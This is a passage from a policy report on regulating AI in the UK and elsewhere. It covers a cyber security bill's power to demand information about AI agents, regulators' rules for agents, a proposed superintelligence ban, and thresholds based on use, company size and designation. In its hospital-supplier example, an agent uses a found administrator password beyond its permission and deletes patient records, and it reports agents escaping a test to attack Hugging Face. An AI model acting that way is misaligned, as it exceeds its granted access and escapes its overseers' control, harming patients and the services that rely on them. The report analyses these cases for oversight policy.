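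Smith explains how the power could apply to companies abroad. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. This could include the developer of an open-weight model, who may have no contract with the organisations using it and may not know who they are. Such a developer would have little information to give about an incident, because the model would have been running on somebody else's computers.

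The government left much of the detail for later. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. This lets ministers change technical rules as agents change, but companies cannot yet tell exactly what they would have to keep or hand over. The government also proposed limiting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States.

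The clause was not in force at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive royal assent.

### A hospital supplier and its agent

Suppose a company runs software that several NHS hospitals use to store blood-test results. The company asks an AI agent to archive duplicate records. The agent doesn't have permission to do this, but it finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to log in. It then deletes thousands of records that were not duplicates, and for six hours doctors cannot see their patients' results.

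The Bill would cover the supplier if it counts as a managed service provider or a regulator has designated it as critical. If neither applies, the hospitals might have to report an incident even though nearly all the evidence is on another company's computers.

A regulated supplier would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. It might then have to tell the affected hospitals what had happened. Because the deadlines run from awareness, a supplier that monitors its agents closely may have to report earlier than one that notices nothing until the hospitals complain. At HelmGuard, Miller found unwanted actions 50 to 100 steps into an agent's task, which suggests that a company without good monitoring could take a long time to understand what went wrong.

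The agent exceeded its instructions and nobody stopped it, so this looks like a clear loss of control. The supplier could still argue that the real cause was the password an engineer left in a file. TechRadar's article similarly attributes the summer's incidents to failures of configuration, monitoring and boundary-setting. In the hospital example, the loss of control and the password both contributed, and a well-drafted clause would cover an incident in which loss of control was one of several causes.

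Officials would need the agent's logs to establish why it deleted the records, but they can demand the logs under this clause only if the cause was a loss of oversight or control. The power will be of little use unless officials can exercise it on reasonable suspicion of such a loss.

If the supplier's security software blocks the login, the agent has done almost the same thing, but the records are safe and the hospitals notice nothing. Similarly, HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Miller notes that, under the Bill, any report of a near miss like this would be voluntary.

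The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the agent logs in and reads the records but changes nothing. Its entries apply if the Bill covers the supplier.

| What the agent does | Must the supplier report it? | Could officials use the clause on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes records and disrupts the service | Yes | Probably |
| Reads records with the administrator's password | Yes, if the breach is significant | Probably |
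| Tries the password and fails | No | No, because there has been no incident |

The agent shows the same tendency to use somebody else's password in all three cases. Officials who want to learn how agents misbehave before patients suffer can learn nearly as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one, with much less harm.

### Objections and replies

Miller reports that in the Commons on 24 November, the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister to name one thing the clause would cover. He replied that he might need to answer by letter. This was a basic question about a clause the government had tabled five weeks earlier, though ministers often promise to write when they don't have a detail to hand.

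The attack on Hugging Face, which Miller says is widely seen as the reason for the clause, may not be a good example of when it would apply. OpenAI and Hugging Face are American technology companies, and the agents were in a test, so there was no hospital, power station or water company to report an incident. The clause would apply more naturally if escaped agents disrupted a British essential service, or if an operator of such a service lost control of its own agent.

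Some peers wanted to bind AI developers directly. An information power applies only after the damage is done, and it doesn't require developers to test whether their agents obey a command to stop. The government defends the narrow scope of the NIS rules by saying that "we regulate only where we must". That is reasonable for a law about essential services, and a cyber security bill may be a poor place for general duties on AI companies. But the government's answer is weaker because it has no other bill for those duties.

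Two US senators announced a tougher proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, companies that build agents and businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability under the Act when the agents hack something. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, whereas a duty to hand over logs mostly helps others learn from them. The American proposal was also only a bill, so neither country had enacted its approach by then.

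The government says it is still considering the question of near misses. It has some reason to be careful. An agent may fail permission checks dozens of times a day for harmless reasons, such as trying to open a folder that somebody has moved, and a duty to report every blocked action would overwhelm regulators with useless reports. A narrower duty could cover attempts to use another person's credentials, switch off monitoring or reach systems outside the agent's task. Spencer's amendment in February showed that Parliament could include prevented failures in the reporting rules, though his wording would have needed similar limits.

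Smith worries instead that the powers are too broad and that Parliament has had too little time to examine them. She points out that the UK has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and depends on access to American and Chinese ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

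These figures are weak evidence against the clause. The UK had no general AI statute when companies delayed those releases, so the 7 per cent must have other causes, perhaps data protection law or commercial priorities. The EU's higher figure suggests that regulation can slow access. But a power that officials use only after an incident gives a developer less reason to delay a launch than a test it must pass beforehand. This does not hold if officials can also order tests as freely as Smith fears.

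Her complaint about timing is stronger. The government tabled the clause late in the Lords, after MPs had finished their detailed work on the Bill, and left much of the substance to regulations. MPs debated the clause in November, though Smith had doubted that this would give them a real chance to examine it. The minister's reply to Onwurah shows how useful a longer examination would have been.

### What existing regulators expect of agents

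The Bill would not cover a personal assistant that shops, reads email and compares loans for its owner. Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the UK in 2026, and several regulators responded at once.

On 16 November, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. The DRCF is a joint forum of regulators, including the ICO, the CMA, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and check later product changes against them. The regulators also want to hear from banks, telecommunications companies and others considering deals with agent providers.

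The members then applied their own laws. On 24 November, the CMA confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The ICO confirmed that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement. The same day, the FCA emphasised that its assessment depends on the activities the agent actually performs.

| Regulator | Law it applies | Who is responsible |
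|---|---|---|
| ICO | Data protection law and the rules on electronic privacy | The organisation that uses the agent to process personal data |
| CMA | Consumer law | The company that offers the agent to consumers |
| FCA | Financial services law | The firm carrying on the regulated activity, even if it relies on another company's agent |

Under the FCA's approach, giving an agent a new ability can change whether its provider needs authorisation. The provider of an assistant that explains a household's spending may not need it. If an update lets the assistant recommend loans or help with applications, the provider may be acting as a credit broker, which is a regulated activity, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

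The ICO's working description of an agent is a system that combines large language models with other tools. On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

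The ICO expects an organisation to choose deliberately how much autonomy an agent has. Permissions, guardrails and approval requirements should match the harm the agent could do with personal data. The ICO suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It also questions whether one general explanation at the start tells people enough about what an agent will do with their data, because the sources and recipients may change each time it runs. The ICO accepts that more notices and approval steps may be necessary, even though they would make the agent more annoying to use.

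Data protection law can apply where the Bill would not. In the hospital example, the supplier had left an administrator's password where its agent could find it. Because the records concern patients, the ICO could treat this as poor security even if the login failed. The supplier would not have to report the failed attempt, so the ICO might never hear about it. However, the supplier would have a duty to restrict the agent's access before anything went wrong. A register of agents and their permissions would also help officials using the new clause, since it would show what the agent should have been doing.

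The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November. The responses will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, so the ICO's current expectations may change.

Companies may also try to settle responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract can decide which company pays for the damage, but the FCA holds that a regulated firm cannot pass its own obligations to a supplier. The customer therefore needs some control over what the supplier changes. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that would let an agent check an order's status but wants to assess a refund feature before the supplier switches it on.

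### A technology or another use of AI?

In law, these regulators treat an agent as another use of AI. The FCA asks whether someone is broking credit, and the ICO asks whether someone is processing personal data. Neither needs to decide whether the system works over "long timeframes", so the weaknesses of Box 1 do not affect them. Both are applying the 2023 context-based approach to a new product, and the Muse launch suggests this approach can work quickly when a company cooperates.

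In practice, however, regulators have started to supervise agents as a distinct group. The DRCF's letter was about personal AI agents, and the ICO's suggestions about owners and permissions would make little sense for a chatbot that only answers questions. The NCSC has taken a similar view in guidance published with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the guidance says agents have many familiar risks, such as poor access control, but can also act unpredictably or misread instructions. It adds that it may be harder to work out when and how something went wrong.

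The Bill goes further than the regulators because it would make an official power depend on whether an agent is involved. The definition of "agent" therefore matters much more in the Bill than in an ICO call for evidence, because an organisation that disputes the label still has the same data protection duties.

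## Other ways to draw the line: by harm, by use, by company or by designation

Parliament could regulate AI without defining agents or any other category of capability. It could choose which AI to regulate by the harm it could do, by what people use it for, or by the size of the company that builds it. It could also let a minister or regulator name individual companies. Lawmakers in the UK, the EU and the United States have proposed or enacted versions of all four methods. The methods differ in what they cover, who decides doubtful cases, and how change affects them.

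### Harm: the superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill banning artificial superintelligence. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his request as a ten minute rule motion, which lets a backbencher give a short speech in favour of a new bill. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

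The bill's definition of "superintelligence", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat "relevant human authorities", for instance by neutralising, circumventing or subverting them. The definition does not mention intelligence, although "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

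ControlAI had put a full draft online before Sobel's motion, but the text before Parliament may not be identical. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill at this stage has a title and a summary and may have no full text. The parliamentary calendar leaves out the word "Security", which appears in the draft's title. The definition is fairly certain because law firms quoted it in September, though with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The draft's other clauses are good evidence of what ControlAI wants, but not reliable evidence of the text before Parliament.

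ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an "AI system" as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. This includes spam filters, so the definition of superintelligence depends on its other conditions. A system need not have harmed anyone to qualify, but it must be able to cause damage by defeating the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

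The list of authorities omits Parliament, the courts, the devolved governments and the companies that run the electricity network. A system that could cut off power across England would surely threaten national security, but a court would have to decide whether it did so by defeating one of the four listed bodies. A protein-design model that helped a terrorist create a dangerous virus would probably fall outside the definition, because the disease would do the damage.

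The definition may also cover too much, because it does not require autonomy. Sobel's earlier kill switch proposal did. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that proposal's definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Without the word "autonomously", the ban could cover dangerous tools that few people would call superintelligent, such as an adaptive hacking tool that a hostile state's officers direct by hand, if it got them past the intelligence services.

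Still, a definition based on harm has an advantage over Box 1 because it doesn't depend on which models are the most advanced today. A system that can defeat the army is dangerous even if a competitor has since built a better one. Parliament can also ban a kind of damage without settling how to define superintelligence or whether anyone can achieve it. Ministers have used the debate over those two questions as a reason for caution, as in the government's answer to the Lords reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

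An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban any system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The first test could cover a highly intelligent system that threatens nobody. ControlAI's definition would not cover such a system, but it is unclear how it would treat one that is harmless only because its developer keeps it off the internet.

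### Knowing in advance

A developer has no safe way to find out whether its system could defeat the British army, and before training it can only guess. That makes this capability an awkward basis for a criminal offence, especially one that carries up to life in prison for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The offence covers anyone who develops superintelligence, whether deliberately or recklessly.

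ControlAI's answer is to regulate "precursors", which are easier to observe than superintelligence itself. The draft has three kinds:

| Precursor | What ministers must put on the list | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, why |
| Skills | Carrying out cyber-attacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills |
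| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Intentional work of this kind is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life |

The skills count only if a system can use them "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. Autonomy therefore matters for the precursors even though it is not part of the definition of superintelligence.

With precursors, a developer has to ask whether its model has become better at breaking into computers by itself, rather than whether it could defeat the army. Evaluators can measure that improvement, subject to the difficulties of capability tests. An improvement is "material" if an expert, on the available evidence, would see it as a meaningful increase.

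Some uncertainty remains because a developer may not discover until training is over that its project has led to a material improvement in a listed skill. If it has, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data, and failing to take them would normally be enough to prove recklessness. A developer that took them all would have a much better defence, but it would not be immune.

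The larger problem is that the listed skills tend to improve as a model's other abilities do. A model that writes better code usually also finds more security flaws. ControlAI evidently anticipated this, because the draft requires precautions against abilities that could indirectly improve a listed skill. In practice, the ban on superintelligence would restrict the development of general-purpose AI in the UK well before anyone came close to building a system that could defeat the army. The precursor rules separate superintelligence from other AI less clearly than Sobel did when he told the Commons that AI promises "vast benefits" and that "superintelligent AI is different".

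Defensive work could also fall within the offence. Suppose a British security company trains an agent to break into banks' networks, with the banks' permission, so that the banks can fix the weaknesses. The agent has the same skill as one built by a criminal, and the company's good intentions are no defence under the draft. The ban also binds the Crown, so AISI might have to consider whether building a better scaffold for its own cyber tests counts as improving a listed skill.

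The rule on accelerants would affect current practice most directly. AISI has told the Prime Minister that companies already use AI to build their next models. The rule would apply where an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person approves them before each important stage. But the offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in the UK, and the leading companies could do that work elsewhere. The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek an international ban, and ControlAI presents it as a first step towards one.

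### The government's response

Ministers accept that superintelligence is possible. Lord Leong told the Lords in February 2026 that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Asked about powers over superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd said that the government must take the possibility seriously and that a range of existing rules already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

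But on the day of Sobel's motion, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not think the ban was the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower action on national security risks. Sobel says that proposals for narrower powers, including his own kill switch, have limits. He argued in PoliticsHome that the deeper problem is what to do about systems more capable than the engineers and security services trying to control them.

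He has a point about the kill switch, because an off-switch is little use against a system that can defeat the people operating it. But that doesn't make this bill the best alternative. A power to inspect and suspend risky training runs, which the draft also contains, would not require a court to decide what superintelligence is.

The bill had very little chance of a debate at its second reading, which Sobel had scheduled for Friday 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons has about five hours for such bills and seldom gets beyond the first few. Bills further down the list can advance only if nobody objects when the clerk reads out their titles. Mondaq expected the bill to go little further without government support.

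### Harm to people's rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights used a broader idea of harm when it called for an AI bill in September 2026. Mondaq quotes the committee's concern about the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights" by AI systems. The supply-chain duties the committee proposes would not depend on whether a model is general-purpose, narrow or highly capable.

A rights-based law could protect Ms Smith, the fictional job applicant, whether the recruitment tool ran on the world's most advanced model or a much weaker one. Courts also have decades of experience deciding cases on privacy, discrimination and fair hearings, but none deciding which models are the most advanced.

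Existing human rights law would not be enough by itself. The Human Rights Act 1998 places duties on public authorities, so a police force that uses facial recognition has to comply with it, but a private employer generally does not. A new Act would have to extend duties to companies, or work through equality and data protection laws, which already bind them.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty, could provide a starting point. In a Lords exchange in February 2026, a peer pointed out that it would bind the UK to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The government said in the same exchange that it would legislate where necessary, but carefully (Westminster Brief, 2026).

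Rights are less helpful for deciding which AI needs checks before release. Nearly any system can affect somebody's privacy or livelihood, so a law needs a way to separate the higher-risk systems from the rest. People also usually bring rights claims only after they have been harmed. The state has a duty to protect life from known dangers, which could justify controls on AI that helps people make biological weapons, but developers cannot work out from that duty which models to test.

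### Use: the EU's risk classes

Westminster Brief reports that Narayan told MPs that "robust regulation at the point of use" was one of the government's three ways of ensuring that companies develop AI responsibly. The EU AI Act also starts from how AI is used, but it defines the classes of use in law instead of leaving them to each regulator.

The Act bans a short list of practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them unfairly. It classes some other uses as high-risk, including use as a safety component in certain regulated products and listed uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Companies that supply high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A third group of systems is subject to transparency duties, so that chatbot users,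 for example, know they are dealing with a machine. The risk classes create no new duties for most other systems.

Quantum Talent's recruitment tool would be high-risk even if its underlying model were weak. The company could know this before writing any code, because it knows what it intends to sell. That is a great advantage over a test that depends on what the finished system can do.

The list of uses omits some other systems that worry governments. The wholesaler's overnight agent can empty a bank account, but paying invoices is not on the list. A university that develops a protein model solely for scientific research would be exempt, even if the model could help someone design a toxin.

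General-purpose models posed a more basic problem. The risk classes depend on a system's intended purpose, as stated by its supplier, and these models have no single purpose. Lawmakers could have classed every such model as high-risk because an employer might use it for recruitment, but then a poetry app would have faced the same requirements as a hiring tool. Regulating only the hiring tool would have left the gap that the UK government saw in Ms Smith's case.

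The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. The final Act has a chapter that requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

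The EU therefore included a category based on capability in a law about uses. The UK government had made much the same change between its 2023 white paper and its 2024 response, although only as a policy proposal. The EU and the UK have very different attitudes to regulation, so they probably both made this exception because rules about uses leave a gap.

### Company: size, spending and revenue

A law can also apply to a company because of the company's own characteristics, rather than those of any one model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this kind of entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Their proposal would apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, which could be identified by their spending on AI research and development.

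The approach suits risks that arise before there is a product. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the important questions were about OpenAI's security and supervision, and would have been the same for any model it was testing. A company's practices also last longer than its models, which it may replace every few months. A law of this kind would have been the most natural way to carry out Labour's manifesto promise to regulate a "handful of companies".

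California's Senate Bill 53 combines a model test with a company test. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the state's compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois also added a revenue test in Senate Bill 315.

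A threshold based on revenue can cover very different companies from one based on spending. The table applies California's test for large developers and an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | Large developer in California? | Above $1 billion in research? |
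|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI developer | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no product yet | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Developer with efficient methods | 4 × 10²⁵ | $900 million | $600 million | No | No |
| Retail chain | None | $60 billion | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |

A revenue test protects small businesses, but the start-up in the second row still matters for safety because investors have given it enough money to train a leading model. California would still treat it as a frontier developer, but with lighter duties. The spending test covers the start-up, but it also covers a retail chain that uses AI to manage its stock. Counting only money spent on training general-purpose models would exclude the retailer, but the test would then need a definition of "general-purpose" again.

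Neither test covers the efficient developer, whose model may be nearly as capable as the leader's. They would also miss the university with a protein model, a small company that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the software firm behind the wholesaler's agent. Company tests are a sensible way to decide who can afford heavy duties, but they can't be relied on to find every dangerous system.

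Thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending are easy to apply, however. Accountants already calculate revenue, and a company knows roughly how much it will spend next year. A fixed sum also goes out of date more slowly than a compute figure, because a better algorithm can change the compute a model needs by a factor of ten but does not usually change revenue that much. A UK law would have to specify worldwide revenue, or it could miss a foreign developer with a dangerous model and few British customers.

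### Designation: two British precedents

Under a designation system, the duties apply to a company only after an official puts it on a list. Two UK statutes for digital companies work roughly this way, but they are only analogies because Parliament passed neither to control the dangers of advanced AI.

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives extra duties to some large internet services, which it divides into categories. Parliament left ministers to set the thresholds, after obtaining research and advice from Ofcom. Under regulations made in 2025, a service falls into Category 1, which has the most duties, if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold is 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's content. Ofcom applies the thresholds and keeps a register of the services that meet them.

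The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court. It feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and have to offer identity checks, which could expose or drive away the anonymous volunteers who write and correct its articles. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025. The judge stressed that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and ministers to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia, and noted that Ofcom had not yet decided the site's category.

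Clear numerical thresholds risked covering an encyclopaedia that hardly anyone had in mind when they talked about dangerous social media. An AI threshold could also cover a charity or a public research institute that trains a large but harmless model. The case also shows the limits of going to court, since the judge could decide whether the minister had acted lawfully but could not choose a better threshold.

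While the Online Safety Act was still a bill, peers won a change that would let ministers put small but risky sites into Category 1. Ministers followed Ofcom's advice and set thresholds based on large numbers of users, which left out small forums that promote suicide or hatred. Those forums must still meet the Act's other duties, but not the extra ones for Category 1. Small biological models raise a very similar problem, because a minister could decide not to use a power that Parliament had provided to cover them.

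The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 relies less on fixed numbers. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance there. The company must also have annual turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has nine months to investigate and consults on its proposed decision. If it gives the company the status, which normally lasts five years, it can write rules for that company.

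The CMA used the power in October 2025 to designate Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. In the search decision, it included Google's AI-generated summaries of search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which it said it would keep under review. Although the decision was about competition, it shows a regulator drawing a line around AI products after looking at how people use them, which is harder to do in a statute.

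A similar power for AI safety would need a test of risk instead of market power. A regulator could consider a developer's models, security, past incidents and number of users together, so a company could not avoid designation just by keeping a model under a published threshold. A leading model may be overtaken within two months, well before a nine-month investigation ends, so designating companies would make more sense than designating models. The regulator would also need to know that a company exists, and small laboratories are harder to find than large companies such as Google.

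Designation can also fail because nobody uses the power to designate, as had happened in finance by January 2026 under the critical third parties regime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal for "designated high-risk systems" could fail in the same way unless the Act set a deadline for the first decisions.

### Letting ministers change the definition

Whichever method Parliament chooses will need updating. Parliament can pass another Act, but that may take a year or more and needs space in the government's timetable. Or it can give ministers the power to change a list or threshold through regulations. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power if the regulations can amend an Act.

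Parliament has two main procedures for considering regulations. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to approve them. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless one House votes against them, usually within 40 days, and the Commons last did this in 1979. MPs and peers normally cannot amend regulations. If a minister proposed a sensible new compute threshold along with an unreasonable list of exemptions, Parliament would have to accept or reject the two together.

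ControlAI's draft shows how much can depend on the choice of procedure. It uses the negative procedure by default and requires the affirmative procedure for new precursor skills. ControlAI seems to have intended the same for new accelerants, but a numbering mistake makes the requirement refer to the wrong subsection. Read literally, the draft would let the Home Secretary add a type of research to the list, and so create a crime with a life sentence, without a vote in either House. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, but an official drafter should fix it first because it affects a criminal offence.

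American lawmakers have divided this power in different ways. Under the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill, the head of a new AI department would adjust the compute threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In California, a state department reviews the definitions annually and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. California's arrangement is slower than the bill's, but it gives companies more warning and makes it harder for one official to exempt a favoured company or regulate a new group.

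In the EU, the Commission can add new high-risk uses within the eight existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, though the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. Adding a ninth area would need new legislation. In a UK Act, Parliament could similarly fix the purpose of the law and the types of harm, and leave the compute figures, tests and revenue levels to regulations.

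Ministers should also have to publish expert advice before changing a threshold, and explain any decision to reject it. AISI would be the obvious source of this advice, although the companies it would advise on control its access to their models.

UK law has a third procedure, called "made affirmative", for emergencies. Regulations take effect at once and lapse if Parliament does not approve them within a set period, often 28 or 40 days. A minister could use it if a new type of model proved dangerous but fell outside the existing thresholds. Governments relied on it heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic, when MPs often debated restrictions weeks after they had come into force.
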